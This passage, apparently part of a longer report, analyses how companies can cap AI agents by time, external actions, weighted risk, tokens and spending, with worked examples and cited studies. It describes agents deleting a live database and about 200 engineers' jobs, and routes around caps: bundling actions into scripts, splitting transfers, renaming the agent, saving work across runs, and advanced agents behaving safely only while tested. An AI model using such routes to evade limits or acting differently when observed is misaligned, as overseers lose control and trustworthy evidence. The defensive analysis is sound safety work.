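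Sumner also reduced the time the agents spent waiting. During the translation, they were told not to run any slow commands. Later, when they were correcting errors, the software ran the compiler's check once at the start of each round instead of after every correction. Anyone who wants more work from a group of agents has reason to make changes like these, and each one increases how much the agents can do within a fixed time cap.

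### What a time cap does well

A time cap can match the hours when people are at work. If the staff who supervise the ordering system leave at six, the company can end every run at six. A cap on external actions or a token budget can't guarantee that a run ends by then. An agent that is allowed 50 external actions and has taken only 20 by six may take the other 30 during the night.

A time cap can also limit how long a fault goes unseen, including a fault that nobody thought to count. Suppose the ordering agent accidentally makes customers' addresses visible on the company's website. This takes one external action and few tokens, but the harm grows the longer the page stays up. With a 30-minute cap and a check at every stop, someone should find the page within half an hour plus the time the check takes. The check has to be thorough enough to find the fault, because stopping the agent doesn't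 take the page down.

In Sumner's project, some faults appeared within minutes and others took longer. About two minutes into the main translation, the agents began to interfere with one another: one set aside unfinished changes, another brought changes back, and then one ran a command that discards unsaved work. Sumner changed their instructions and restarted them. If nobody had been watching, a 30-minute cap could have let them continue for another 28 minutes. The new version passed the whole test suite before Sumner merged it, but the project still introduced 19 known regressions, meaning things that had worked before and no longer did.

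A company can test whether its time cap is short enough by calculating how many external actions an agent could take before a reviewer responds. This is the agent's external actions per minute multiplied by the reviewer's response time in minutes. The ordering agent takes 1.3 external actions a minute at its original speed and 2.2 with the faster model, and the 16 fast sub-agents together take about 36.

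| Agents | Reviewer responds in 1 minute | Reviewer responds in 5 minutes | Nobody responds before the 30-minute cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| One, at the original speed | 1 | 7 | 40 |
| One, writing 2.5 times as fast | 2 | 11 | 67 |
| Sixteen, writing 2.5 times as fast | 36 | 178 | 1,067 |

In the last column, the cap replaces the reviewer because it is the only thing that stops the agents. A company that would accept 40 unchecked external actions can use a 30-minute cap with the original agent. With the faster model, it would have to shorten the cap to 18 minutes, which is still enough for one repair. With 16 fast sub-agents, the cap would have to be 68 seconds, and none of them could finish a repair in that time, so no time cap would both allow the work and keep the number of unchecked actions at 40.

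One minute is a fast response for someone with other work to do, but it would have been too slow at PocketOS, where the agent deleted the database in nine seconds.

One remedy is to add up the time of all the agents, so that 16 sub-agents working for one minute use 16 minutes of the allowance. At the faster speed, thirty agent-minutes would allow 1.67 repairs, and 67 external actions rather than 1,067, however many sub-agents took part. But the company would then need software that tracks every sub-agent, which is less simple than an outside timer, and the total would no longer correspond to the hours that staff are present. A faster model would also still do more in each agent-minute, so a company worried about the reviewer's workload would need to limit external actions per minute as well.

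## Capping the number of actions

A cap on external actions doesn't become looser when the agent gets faster. The ordering agent takes 40 external actions per repair whether it finishes in 30 minutes or 18, so a cap of 50 allows about the same amount of change to the live system at either speed. But someone first has to define an action and install a counter that the agent can't bypass.

### What to count

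Model calls are the easiest actions to count because the harness makes every one of them, and many products limit them by default. Such a cap works well against an agent stuck in a loop. The number of model calls is a poor measure of damage, though, because one reply from the model may contain several tool calls or none. The ordering agent makes 150 model calls and 200 tool calls, and neither count measures how many customers received a message.

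Tool calls are closer to what the agent does, but 160 of the 200 stay inside its own workspace. A company that capped tool calls to limit damage would mostly prevent the agent from reading files and running tests. It would also penalise careful work, because checking the supplier's price list before changing a price takes an extra call.

External actions are the better count for most of the harms the company fears, but the company first has to decide, for each tool, whether a call changes anything outside the workspace. People may disagree about a file saved to a shared folder or a message to a colleague. A command-line tool is harder to classify because one command may list files and the next may delete the live database. The cautious rule is to count anything unclear as external.

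### Weighting actions by consequence

A plain count gives a corrected typo the same weight as a change to the payment system. *The Controllability Trap* (2026), a proposal for governing military agents, instead scores every tool call from 0 to 1 for irreversibility. A database query that changes nothing scores 0, and transmitting permission to release a weapon scores 1. The agent's software adds up the scores, and when the total reaches a budget set by the commander, the agent must pause until a person authorises it to continue.

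Suppose the ordering agent's 40 external actions are 25 price changes weighted at 0.1 each, 14 customer messages at 1 each and one change to the payment system at 0.2. The total is 16.7. The messages make up 84% of it and the payment change about 1%. The payment change has a low weight because staff can restore the old settings, but restoring them won't bring back customers who couldn't pay in the meantime. A useful weight has to reflect how much harm an action does as well as whether someone can undo it.

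Mohammadi (2026), in *The Irreversibility Budget*, prices every action at the loss that would remain after all possible recovery. Because that loss is uncertain, the price is a high estimate, such as an amount the real loss would exceed only 5% of the time. In his simulation of agents that buy supplies, the price was 52% of an order's value, so a company willing to risk $250,000 a day could allow nine orders of $50,000 or 32 orders of $15,000. *Insuring Every Action* (2026) uses the same idea, borrowed from insurance. A gate prices each action before the agent takes it, and if the price exceeds the remaining reserve, the gate substitutes a safer action or refers the decision to a person.

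These prices are hard to find. The ordering company probably has no record of what a wrong delivery date costs it, let alone a figure that the loss would exceed only 5% of the time. Mohammadi takes prices from a specification that the agent can't edit, and charges any action the system doesn't recognise at the highest rate that could apply. He concedes that actual losses can still exceed the budget if the specification is wrong or if one cause makes many actions go wrong together.

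Separate caps for different classes of action are cruder but much easier to set. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026), a design for agents that manage a company's servers, lets an agent read anything and make changes freely in a development environment. The agent needs approval to change the live system and can't delete anything there. The ordering company could allow 30 price changes and 20 customer messages per run, and require approval for any payment change.

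Classes of action should depend on how easily people would notice a mistake, as well as how easily they could reverse it. In *Give the Agent a Budget, Not a Token*, Malhotra (2026) describes how his team at Anthropic lets agents switch disabled software tests back on but leaves switching tests off to people. Both changes are simple to reverse. But if an agent wrongly switches a test on, the test fails and everyone can see the mistake, whereas if it wrongly switches one off, every check still passes while a bug moves towards customers.

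### How scripts defeat a plain count

An agent that can write code can put many operations in one script and ask the harness to run it once. *Executable Code Actions Elicit Better LLM Agents* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) tested this on 82 tasks that typically needed several tools. The best model tested averaged 5.5 turns when it wrote code, compared with more than 7.5 when it requested tools individually. It also solved more of the tasks when it wrote code.

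Suppose the ordering agent went further and did its 160 internal operations with eight scripts of 20 operations each, and its 40 external actions with four scripts of ten. The repair would be the same, but some of the counts would be much lower.

| What the company counts | One operation at a time | Twelve scripts |
|---|---|---|
| Model calls, including the closing message | 150 | 13 |
| Tool calls that the harness runs | 200 | 12 |
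| External actions that take place | 40 | 40 |

With a cap of 50 tool calls, the original agent would stop a quarter of the way through its repair. The agent with scripts could finish four repairs, using 48 tool calls to take 160 external actions.

Agents may bundle actions even when they aren't trying to evade the cap, because developers encourage it to save time and money. Anthropic's *Programmatic tool calling*, a page of developer documentation, gives the example of checking 20 employees' expenses against their budgets. Looking up each employee separately takes 20 trips through the model, while one script does all the lookups in a single trip. Anthropic's *Introducing advanced tool use on the Claude Developer Platform* (2025) reports that this method reduced token use by 37% on complex research tasks.

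The saving from scripts depends on the work, and it is small when the model has to evaluate each result before choosing the next step. On a set of customer-service tasks with one or two calls per turn, Anthropic found that scripts left scores unchanged and raised costs by about 8%. The same cap on tool calls can therefore be strict for one job and have almost no effect on another.

The harness can count the extra operations only if the script reaches its tools in a way that exposes each call. In Anthropic's version, the script pauses at every tool call and passes the request to the developer's software, which can count all 200. Anthropic also counts each call separately toward its rate limits. An ordinary script that connects directly to the ordering database doesn't pause, so the harness records one command however many prices the script changes.

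Agents can also get around a limit by splitting an action. In one of Mohammadi's simulations, each purchase was limited to $50,000, and an attacker got a $1.5 million transfer through by dividing it into smaller pieces. When the money at risk counted against a shared budget, only $459,000 went through, however finely the attacker divided the transfer. A company often needs to limit both the number of actions, to restrain splitting, and the size of each one, to restrain bundling. For example, an agent limited to fifty messages with at most five recipients each can reach no more than 250 customers.

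### Counting at the affected service

The ordering system could count the changes itself as they arrive. Its count would then include changes made by scripts, sub-agents and a program the agent left running in the background, as well as changes made with a password or access token that the agent found somewhere, as at PocketOS. A counter in the harness may record each of these as a single harmless-looking command, or miss it.

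Malhotra describes an incident that led engineers to add such a counter. An agent was clearing unused jobs from a shared group of computers. One step of its command produced an empty result, which removed the filter for unused jobs, so the command matched every job. In 90 seconds, the agent removed about 200 jobs belonging to roughly 20 engineers. Some were long training jobs that may not have saved their progress. The agent was using its operator's access rights, so nothing it did was technically forbidden.

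A neighbouring team then made the computers' control system refuse deletions beyond a fixed number per hour, with separate limits for different types of job and areas of the system. People can override the limits in exceptional cases, but not from inside an agent's session.

*Containing the Autonomous Operator* combines checks at a gateway with checks on the servers. The agent can reach the servers over the network only through the gateway, which checks each action, and the servers check every change again when it arrives. The gateway can record which agent requested an action and why, while the servers' check would still apply if a change arrived by another route.

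A service can only hold an agent to a limit if it knows which agent is calling. Malhotra points out that if agents supply their own names, one that has used up the allowance for "Sachin" can call itself "Sachin two" and start again. His team uses a separate program to attach the name to every request.

The service must also count the right unit. A single database command can change every price in the catalogue, so the ordering system should count price changes rather than commands. Some services belong to other companies. If the ordering company's email provider has no per-agent limit, the ordering company will have to route messages through its own counter.

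### Osogami's proposal to regulate by actions

*AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations* (Osogami, 2025) gives the most developed argument for capping actions. Osogami, a researcher at IBM in Tokyo, wants a rule that would keep advanced agents from causing human extinction or an irreversible global catastrophe, and that would apply no matter how developers built the agent.

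His simplest rule limits how many actions an agent may take in a row without a person. Once there is enough evidence that all sequences of T − 1 actions carry very low risk, agents may take T actions in a row. If experience then shows that sequences of T actions also carry very low risk, the limit can rise to T + 1. An agent that hasn't finished when it reaches the limit can consult a person and continue under careful supervision.

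Only designated actions count towards T. Osogami suggests counting actions with tangible effects, such as calls to outside services and interactions with people or physical systems, and ignoring individual tokens and internal reasoning. For the ordering agent, this count would be close to the number of external actions.

When several agents work together, counting each agent's actions separately would miss what they do jointly. For example, one agent may pass its results to a second, and both may then continue in parallel. Osogami treats their combined actions as one graph, whose links show how one action leads to others, and applies the same rule to the graph's size. A graph of N actions is acceptable once all graphs of N − 1 actions have proved very safe. If ten sub-agents took four external actions each, they would use 40 actions from their shared allowance.

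Developers or deployers would file three things with a regulator:

- the action space, which is a description of everything the agent may do on its own;
- the autonomy limit, which is the longest sequence allowed before a person must intervene, with an explanation of how they count it;
- the safety evidence, which includes test results and records from shorter sequences.

The regulator would use the filing to decide whether the agent could be deployed. Limits would vary by type of agent, so one that controls machinery might have a lower limit than one that writes documents.

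Osogami prefers counting an agent's actions to observing the state of the world. Research on safe agents usually takes the second approach, often by labeling certain states unsafe or measuring how much an action disturbs the agent's surroundings. This works in small simulated worlds that the software can observe completely. In the real world, an agent observes only a fraction of its surroundings, and nobody knows which features would warn of a global catastrophe. But people design the list of actions an agent can take, and its software can record every action it takes. Osogami also objects to limiting the computation an agent uses while it works, partly because it is unclear where one run of computation ends.

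Osogami's reasoning is weaker for everyday harms. The ordering company knows which parts of the world it cares about, and it can check whether prices match the supplier's list or whether customers can still pay. Whether an action is dangerous can also depend on the state of the world. For example, deleting a storage volume is routine if it holds test data but disastrous if it holds the live database. Osogami therefore requires a sequence to be safe when started from any state the agent would normally encounter, which he admits may look overly conservative.

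### Whether one more action is always a small step

The rule depends on two assumptions, which Osogami sets out in an appendix. The first is that no single action taken from a very safe state can cause a catastrophe. The second is that a very safe sequence of N − 1 actions leaves the world in a very safe state. If both hold, the Nth action after such a sequence can't cause a catastrophe.

He also gives a mathematical version, in which an unknown function g assigns a danger score to every sequence z, and a sequence is acceptable if g(z) ≤ 0. He assumes that the scores of two sequences never differ by more than the distance between them. If g(z) ≤ −1, any sequence within a distance of 1 from z scores at most 0, so it is acceptable. When distance means the difference in length, a very safe record at 1,000 actions justifies allowing 1,001.

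Under this distance, two sequences of equal length are at distance zero, so the assumption gives them the same danger score. Forty correct delivery notices would get the same score as forty messages that leak customers' addresses. The score could instead describe the most dangerous sequence of each length, but then the evidence has to cover that sequence. An agent with only ten possible actions has 10^40 possible sequences of 40, so testers can try only a tiny fraction. Osogami mentions more detailed ways to compare sequences, but prefers length for regulation because it is simple and applies broadly.

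Small steps can also add up to an unsafe length. With the earlier 1 in 10,000 chance of harm per external action, extending a run from 40 actions to 41 raises its risk only from 0.40% to 0.41%, but 960 such extensions raise it to 9.5%. Osogami's rule should prevent this, because it requires each length to be very safe, not just similar to the previous one. But the company would have to notice when the risk had become too high, and comparing neighbouring lengths wouldn't help, because telling 0.40% from 0.41% by the usual statistical standards would take more than six million runs of each length.

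A dangerous plan may also need very few actions. The ordering agent could export the customer list to a file, as it might for a routine report, and then email the file to the wrong supplier, exposing every customer's address in two ordinary actions. Osogami's main protection against single disastrous actions is to leave them off the agent's list of permitted actions. He adds that an agent isn't ready for deployment if its action space is so open-ended that nobody can ensure the individual actions are safe. Taken literally, this would exclude most coding agents, because a command line lets them do almost anything the computer permits.

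Osogami concedes that length is not a direct proxy for risk. He argues that longer sequences make more outcomes possible, so the number of dangerous sequences grows with length, even though many long sequences are harmless. This supports having some limit but doesn't show where to set it.

He also has no solution for agents that cooperate by accident. A central controller can count the actions of agents it directs, and separate agents that know they are collaborating can report their actions to one another. Neither method works for agents that don't know about each other. In Mohammadi's simulation, fifty purchasing agents, each within its own limits, responded to the same price alert, and their combined orders exceeded the company's risk limit in all 300 runs, by a factor of 2.4 on average. With 1,000 agents, the factor was 48. A shared budget prevented this because all the agents belonged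 to one company, but no such budget covers agents at different companies.

Enforcement is another weak point. Osogami suggests that the agent could count its own actions and stop at the limit, perhaps because developers have made stopping part of its goal. But an agent that loses count or ignores the limit would keep working. Malhotra reports that one written instruction to his team's agents works about 80% of the time, so the team uses separate software to enforce hard limits. Osogami acknowledges that malicious developers could get around the technical limit, and proposes relying on legal penalties to deter them.

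### What a clean record proves

Osogami's rule depends on evidence that shorter sequences are very safe, and the evidence will usually be a record with no harm in it. Suppose a company has completed n independent runs without harm. If the true chance of harm per run is p, the chance of such a record is (1 − p)^n, which is close to e^(−pn) when p is small. The largest p that the record leaves plausible, at 95% confidence, is the one that gives a clean record only 5% of the time:

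e^(−pn) = 0.05, so pn ≈ 3 and p ≈ 3/n

After 300 runs without a failure, the company can say only that the failure rate is probably below 1%. Mohammadi's budget also had no failures in 300 simulated runs, but he puts the upper limit at 1.3% because he used a slightly more cautious formula.

To show that fewer than 1 run in 10,000 does harm, the company needs about 30,000 clean runs. The earlier figure of 750 runs was lower because it was for a rate of 1 in 10,000 per action, while Osogami's rule applies to whole sequences. At $52.50 and 30 minutes each, 30,000 runs would cost about $1.6 million and take 625 days one after another, or about ten days with 64 agents at once. One harmful run would raise the number needed to about 47,000.

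This would pay for testing at only one run length. A record of 40-action runs contains no 41st actions, so raising the limit from 40 to 50 one action at a time would take ten rounds of testing, which would total 300,000 runs and cost about $16 million. Osogami suggests that developers could pool their evidence, which would help if they used the same model with similar tools and tasks. He accepts that his approach would slow the growth of agents' autonomy, and says this is intentional.

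Showing that the catastrophes Osogami has in mind are rare enough would require an impractical number of test runs. A 1 in 10,000 chance of extinction per run would be intolerable, and showing a rate below 1 in a billion would take 3 billion runs without a catastrophe. The calculation also assumes that the test runs resemble future use. Osogami warns that advanced agents may recognise a test and behave harmlessly until it is over, in which case even 3 billion harmless runs would be weak evidence of safety.

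The filing is useful even without this evidence, because a company that has written down what its agent may do, how many times, and what counts as doing it once has already decided what an action cap must specify.

### Limits that refill over time

A cap on actions per minute helps when an agent acts faster than its supervisor can follow. The usual design gives the agent an allowance that refills at a steady rate up to a maximum. Each external action uses one unit, and when none are left, the agent must wait. The maximum, called the burst allowance, is the number of actions the agent can take at once after a quiet period. Engineers call this design a token bucket, where "token" means a unit of the allowance rather than a piece of a language model's text.

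Suppose the ordering company sets a refill rate of one external action per minute and a burst allowance of ten. Starting with a full allowance, the most the agent can do in t minutes is:

10 + t external actions

At its original speed, the agent spreads 40 external actions over 30 minutes. The limit allows a burst of 10 plus one a minute, which comes to 40 in that time, so the repair finishes on schedule. The faster agent takes 2.2 external actions a minute, so it uses up the burst allowance after about eight minutes and then has to slow to one a minute. It also finishes after 30 minutes, instead of 18. Sixteen fast sub-agents sharing the same limit would use up the burst in about 17 seconds, and together could take 40 external actions in half an hour instead of 1,067.

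If a supervisor can check two actions a minute, and the agent takes ten at once and then one a minute, she will catch up after ten minutes. Allowing a smaller burst would reduce her backlog but delay ordinary work. Even with a burst of ten, an agent with 20 delivery notices to send would have to spread the last ten over ten minutes.

Under the same limit, the agent in Malhotra's incident could have deleted at most 11 jobs in 90 seconds, instead of about 200, if the control system had counted every deleted job.

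An allowance that refills steadily is safer than one that resets on the hour. With a limit of 60 actions per hour that resets at 11:00, an agent could take 60 actions at 10:59 and another 60 a minute later. If the system rejects requests over the limit, the agent may keep retrying, and each retry is another model call. At the invented run's average of 84,500 tokens read per call, retrying every ten seconds for ten minutes would cost about $21. The harness can avoid this by holding the request until the allowance refills.

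A refilling limit doesn't bound the total, as the example shows over longer periods.

| Time since the agent started | Most external actions allowed |
|---|---|
| 1 minute | 11 |
| 5 minutes | 15 |
| 30 minutes | 40 |
| 14 hours, from 6 p.m. to 8 a.m. | 850 |
| One week | 10,090 |

If each action has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing harm, the agent has about an 8% chance of taking at least one harmful action overnight. Its slow pace doesn't help anyone catch the harm, because nobody is watching. A cap of 50 external actions per run would stop the agent after 40 minutes at the earliest, and it would then have to wait for someone to arrive in the morning.

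## Capping tokens, computation and spending

A token budget limits spending and also limits what an agent does inside its own workspace, such as testing attack code, which a cap on external actions doesn't. But tokens, computation and money don't always rise and fall together, so a company has to know which of them it is capping.

### What the company pays for and what it can see

Providers charge different prices for different kinds of token. As Bai and colleagues explain, written tokens cost the most because the model has to produce them one at a time. Text that the model reads for the first time costs less, and text that the provider has recently processed costs the least, because the provider keeps the results in a cache and reuses them. Some providers, including Anthropic, also charge for putting text into the cache.

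Many models write out their reasoning before they reply. The provider may hide that text from the customer but still charges for it. *Same Context, Different Agents* (2026), a study of agents that work with data, priced reasoning tokens at the same rate as output tokens.

| Quantity | In the invented run | Who can see it |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens read | 12.675 million | The company, from the usage record of each call |
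| Cached tokens among those read | Up to 12.516 million | The provider, and the company if the usage record includes them |
| Tokens written, including hidden reasoning | 90,000 | The company sees the count but perhaps not the text |
| Arithmetic operations | Unknown | The provider |
| Dollars | $52.50 without caching, about $7.44 with it | The company, from the price list or the bill |

Usage records vary between providers. In *Same Context, Different Agents*, the records for three OpenAI models listed cached tokens but the records for Gemini and GLM did not, so the study could give only an upper limit on what Gemini and GLM cost.

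Arithmetic operations are the hardest to count because estimating them requires knowing the model's size and design, which many developers keep secret. Osogami adds that running costs vary so much between models that a count of operations is a poor measure of the effective amount of computation. In practice, a company that wants to cap computation has to cap tokens or spending.

Caching lets an agent do much more work under the same dollar cap. *The Harness Effect* (2026), an analysis of what agents cost to run, puts the price of cached text at roughly a tenth of normal. In the invented run, the first call reads 10,000 new tokens and each later call adds 1,000, so only 159,000 of the 12.675 million tokens are new. At the invented prices, the new text costs $0.64, rereading the rest from the cache costs about $5, and writing costs $1.80. The total is $7.44, excluding any charge for filling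 the cache. If the company set a cap of $52.50 and then switched caching on, the cap would pay for seven repairs.

Caching also changes what the money is spent on. In the invented run, writing makes up 3% of the cost without caching and 24% with it. In *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026), Smékal found that written tokens made up 2.7% of all tokens but 51.1% of the cost in 2,700 runs of Kimi K3 on five programming tasks. Bai and colleagues found instead that cached text was the largest cost at every stage of the work with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Smékal explains that the split depends on the provider's prices and on how much of the text comes from the cache. A cap on total tokens therefore mainly limits rereading, while a dollar cap may limit either reading or writing, depending on the model.

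### How the total grows with each call

Because the harness resends the history, each call reads more than the one before. Let c be the number of tokens in the context at the first call, and d the number that each call adds. The first call reads c tokens, the second reads c + d, and the Nth reads c + (N − 1)d. Together, N calls read:

N·c + d·N(N − 1)/2

The first term is the starting text, which the model reads N times. The second is the rereading of text added later, which grows with the square of the number of calls. In the invented run, c is 10,000 and d is 1,000, so 150 calls read 1.5 million + 11.175 million = 12.675 million tokens. If the agent made 300 calls, it would read 3 million + 44.85 million = 47.85 million tokens, about 3.8 times as many.

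Doubling a token budget therefore allows less than twice the work. The invented run uses 12.765 million tokens, including those the agent writes. With twice that budget, the agent could make 216 calls instead of 150, an increase of only 44%. Doubling a budget that counts only written tokens would double the number of calls to 300, but without caching, such a budget would leave out most of what the company pays for.

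Under this formula, a token budget also allows many more calls across several short runs than in one long run. A sub-agent that starts from the same 10,000 tokens and makes 15 calls uses 264,000 tokens. The budget for one repair would cover 48 such sub-agents, which could make 720 calls between them instead of 150. If they took external actions as often as the ordering agent does, they would take 192 instead of 40. Not every job can be split this way, because each sub-agent starts without knowing what the others have learned, but the company still can't rely on a token budget to limit the number of external actions.

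The harness can slow the growth by replacing old text with a summary. Suppose it cut the context back to 10,000 tokens after every 75 calls. Over 300 calls, the model would read 14.1 million tokens instead of 47.85 million, not counting the tokens needed to write the summaries, and doubling the calls would only double the reading. Summarizing doesn't always save money. In *Same Context, Different Agents*, adding summaries raised the cost per task by 20% to 80%, depending on the group of models. One possible reason is that a new summary replaces text the provider would have reread at the cached price.

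Settings unrelated to the size of the job also change the total. When Smékal replaced a full description of a task with a short statement of what the user wanted, the average cost rose by 29.7%. Raising the model's thinking effort from the lowest setting to the highest increased the cost from about $0.12 to $0.56 per run. If an employee raises that setting on the ordering agent, a budget that once covered the repair might cover only part of it.

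### How success rises with the budget

Expensive runs are often bad ones, which can make a tight budget look harmless. Bai and colleagues ranked four attempts at each problem by cost. Success rose slightly from the cheapest attempt to the second cheapest and then levelled off. In the expensive attempts, the agents kept reopening and editing the same files, and a token budget can stop an agent that is stuck in this way. The models also used more tokens on problems that all of them failed than on problems that all of them solved.

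However, a high bill under one fixed set of conditions mostly shows that the agent is having trouble. Researchers have to vary the budget to find out what a larger one adds. UK AISI's *More compute, more capability* does this on its narrow cyber tasks, in which an agent has to find a weakness in a system and retrieve hidden text. About 8% of these tasks required a budget of at least 10 million tokens to solve, and some required up to 50 million.

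UK AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, written with the security company Irregular, gives a rule of thumb that each doubling of the token budget adds about the same amount to the success rate. As an illustration, it suggests that a model with 5% success at 2 million tokens might reach 30% at 50 million, a little over 5 percentage points per doubling. Halving the budget would therefore do little to prevent break-ins, and a company would have to cut it by a large factor to make success much less likely.

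These attempts were also cheap, costing about $10 each on average and always less than $60 with a limit of 50 million tokens. A spending limit of $60 per agent, as in the earlier example with sub-agents, would not have stopped any of them.

Outside cybersecurity, the benefit of a larger budget varies widely. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) tested six models from Anthropic and OpenAI on five sets of tasks, using the same harness. The budget counted all the tokens a model read, wrote and used for reasoning. Each model attempted each task ten times, with feedback on the quality of its answers in only five of them. During each attempt, it could submit new answers until it ran out of tokens or kept repeating itself. The table shows how much scores improved when the researchers raised the budget above the largest that other testers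 typically use.

| Tasks | Typical largest budget, in tokens | Raised to | Average gain, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software repairs (SWE-Bench Pro) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| Command-line work (TerminalBench) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| Advanced maths (FrontierMath) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Expert questions (Humanity's Last Exam) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| Medical questions (HealthBench) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

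UK AISI also found that going from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised scores on the same two sets of software tasks by about 25%. This is consistent with the small gains on software because most of the improvement comes early. By 7 or 16 million tokens, the agents had solved nearly everything they were going to solve. The maths result is the least certain, since it comes from only 12 problems and varied greatly between models.

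Feedback also increased the gain on the expert questions, which was 15.5 points when models learned whether they were right and 8.3 when they didn't. An agent trying to break into a network gets such feedback from the network itself, because a password either works or doesn't. That may be one reason larger budgets help so much with cyber tasks, where all ten models in the data were still improving at 50 million tokens.

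Published scores often come without the information a company needs to choose a budget. McFadyen and colleagues looked at 61 sources that reported results on these tests, including developers' announcements and public rankings. Of these, 69% did not state a token limit and 93% did not state a cost limit.

### A break-in that takes 30 million tokens

UK AISI's simulation The Last Ones is the public test that most closely resembles the break-in the ordering company fears. The agent starts by exploring a company's network and must complete 32 steps to take it over. UK AISI estimates this would take a human expert about 20 hours. No model UK AISI tested finished with a budget under 30 million tokens, which fits its wider finding that tasks that take people longer also need more tokens.

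Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish. According to UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, it succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts with a budget of 100 million tokens, and completed 22 steps on average. In May 2026, Shah reported in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* that a newer version had finished in 6 of 10 attempts. With so few attempts, luck could explain some of the difference.

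A cap of 15 million tokens would allow the ordering agent's repair but prevent the full attack, which required 30 million. However, the attack used only about twice as many tokens as the repair, and at a company whose repairs used 40 million, any cap that allowed them would also allow the attack.

A cap that stops an attack partway through might not prevent the damage. Claude Opus 4.6 never finished The Last Ones, a simulated network attack with 32 steps, but it completed 16 steps on average, and an intruder who gets halfway through a real network may already have stolen passwords. But the simulated network had no defenders, and the agents were not penalized for setting off alarms. Attacking a well-defended network would probably take more tokens.

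A dollar cap separates the two jobs less well. McFadyen and colleagues list a cap of about $80 for runs on The Last Ones, not much more than the $52.50 the repair costs without caching.

### A cap of $300 and 72 hours

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, capped both spending and time when it tested whether models could solve open problems in mathematics. Its *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes 68 problems connected with the mathematician Paul Erdős, all unsolved in August 2026. An agent had to write a proof or disproof that a computer program could check. Each attempt ended when the agent had used $300 or 72 hours of working time, whichever came first.

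Five models made one attempt at each problem. A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two, one for $218 in 15 hours and the other for $247 in 16 hours. The other models solved none. Epoch AI reports that every failed attempt ran out of budget, but does not give the number that hit each limit.

The $300 budget probably ran out before the 72-hour time limit. The two successful attempts cost about $15 an hour, and at that rate $300 lasts 20 hours. Epoch AI's figure of roughly $20,000 for the whole benchmark run is also close to the cost of 68 attempts at $300 each. The time limit was still useful, because an agent can start a calculation that runs for days while using hardly any tokens.

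Epoch AI then made further attempts with Astra, using larger budgets and different agent setups. Over all attempts, Astra solved five of the problems at least once, including three it had not solved before. It solved one of these three twice, for $405 and $1,384, and the other two for $363 and $617. The original $300 cap would have stopped all four of these solutions. Astra solved one of the original two problems in all six attempts, at costs from $47 to $271, so a $100 cap would have stopped only some of them.

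The cost of a successful attempt understates the cost of success because it leaves out the failed attempts. Across all attempts, Epoch AI used more than $220,000 of computation, or over $44,000 for each of the five problems. Irregular recommends a similar measure, cost per success, which divides the total cost of all attempts by the number of successes. UK AISI and Irregular found that, on difficult cyber tasks, this cost first falls as the budget per attempt rises, because more attempts succeed, and then rises as agents use the extra tokens on attempts that have already gone wrong. The lowest cost per success across these budgets is more useful for judging whether a cap would deter an attacker than the cost of one lucky run.

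In Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), the agent could check how much time and how many tokens it had left. Epoch AI calculated each model's token costs at the provider's standard prices, and recalculated them later if the model had no published price yet. A company testing an unreleased model would also be unable to enforce an exact dollar cap without knowing the model's price.

By 29 October 2026, 17 of the 68 problems had solutions, many of them from a release of more than 700 proofs by OpenAI. The score of two problems in 68 was accurate for Astra at $300 an attempt, but it was a poor predictor of how many would be solved within two months using other models, budgets and methods.

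### Osogami's objections to limiting computation

Osogami prefers to limit actions and gives four reasons why limiting the computation an agent uses while it works would not be enough to prevent a global catastrophe. These problems are less serious for a company capping its own agent, but each still causes some trouble.

One objection, which Osogami raised in 2025, is that researchers know much less about how ability grows with this kind of computation than with the computation used in training. The relationship depends on the task, the model and the method of reasoning. UK AISI's curves have since filled part of the gap, at least for cyber tasks. But they also support his point that the relationship varies by task, since a larger budget added 12 points in advanced maths and almost nothing on medical questions. A regulator would struggle to find one limit that suited every use, but a company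 can test its own agent on its own jobs at several budgets.

Osogami also points out that several people can run the same agent on the same problem, perhaps without knowing about one another. Each run stays within the limit, but the chance that at least one agent finds a harmful shortcut rises with the number of runs. A shared budget deals with this within one company. To test how splitting such a budget affects success, McFadyen and colleagues compared one long attempt with ten short ones that used the same total number of tokens, counting a success if any of the ten succeeded. Splitting added about 3 points on maths and software repairs and 6 on command-line work. It added far more on the expert and medical questions (19 and 28 points), where a model can give a fresh answer without a long series of steps. The comparison didn't include cyber tasks. Nobody adds up the tokens used across separate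 companies, so Osogami's objection has no answer there yet.

He also objects that it's often unclear where one run of computation ends, because an agent can save its results for later. Suppose the ordering agent uses 15 million tokens to map a supplier's network and saves its notes. Its next run can start from those notes and use another 15 million. The company can account for this by counting all the agent's tokens over a week as well as in each run, but neither count includes work that someone else has done. If the agent finds a working attack on the internet that took many millions of tokens to produce, it might need only a few thousand to read it.

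The last objection concerns agents that keep learning. An agent might work out a long series of steps through computation-heavy trial and error, then retrain its model to produce the whole series at once. Repeating the series would then take very little computation. A company that uses a fixed version of a model can rule out retraining during a run, but not a simpler form of the same problem, in which the agent saves a successful script and runs it again with a single tool call. The company would have to review what the agent saves, because the token count would show a drop in use but not the reason for it.

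### Why the same cap allows more over time

A dollar cap allows an agent to do more when token prices fall. According to *AI Token Futures Market* (2026), a proposal for trading tokens as a commodity, the price of output from a model as good as GPT-4 fell from about $60 per million tokens in early 2023 to less than $1.50 in early 2025. If the ordering company's prices fell 40-fold, its $52.50 would pay for 40 repairs instead of one, and the agent would take 1,600 external actions instead of 40. If each action had a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing harm, the chance of any harm would rise from 0.4% to 15%.

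Prices may not keep falling at this rate. *AI Token Futures Market* attributes the decline partly to better models and chips and partly to providers selling below cost to win customers, which they could stop doing. The figures are also for a fixed level of ability, while many companies move to better models as they appear. On 6 October 2026, the most expensive model in *Same Context, Different Agents* cost $50 per million written tokens, not much below GPT-4's price in early 2023.

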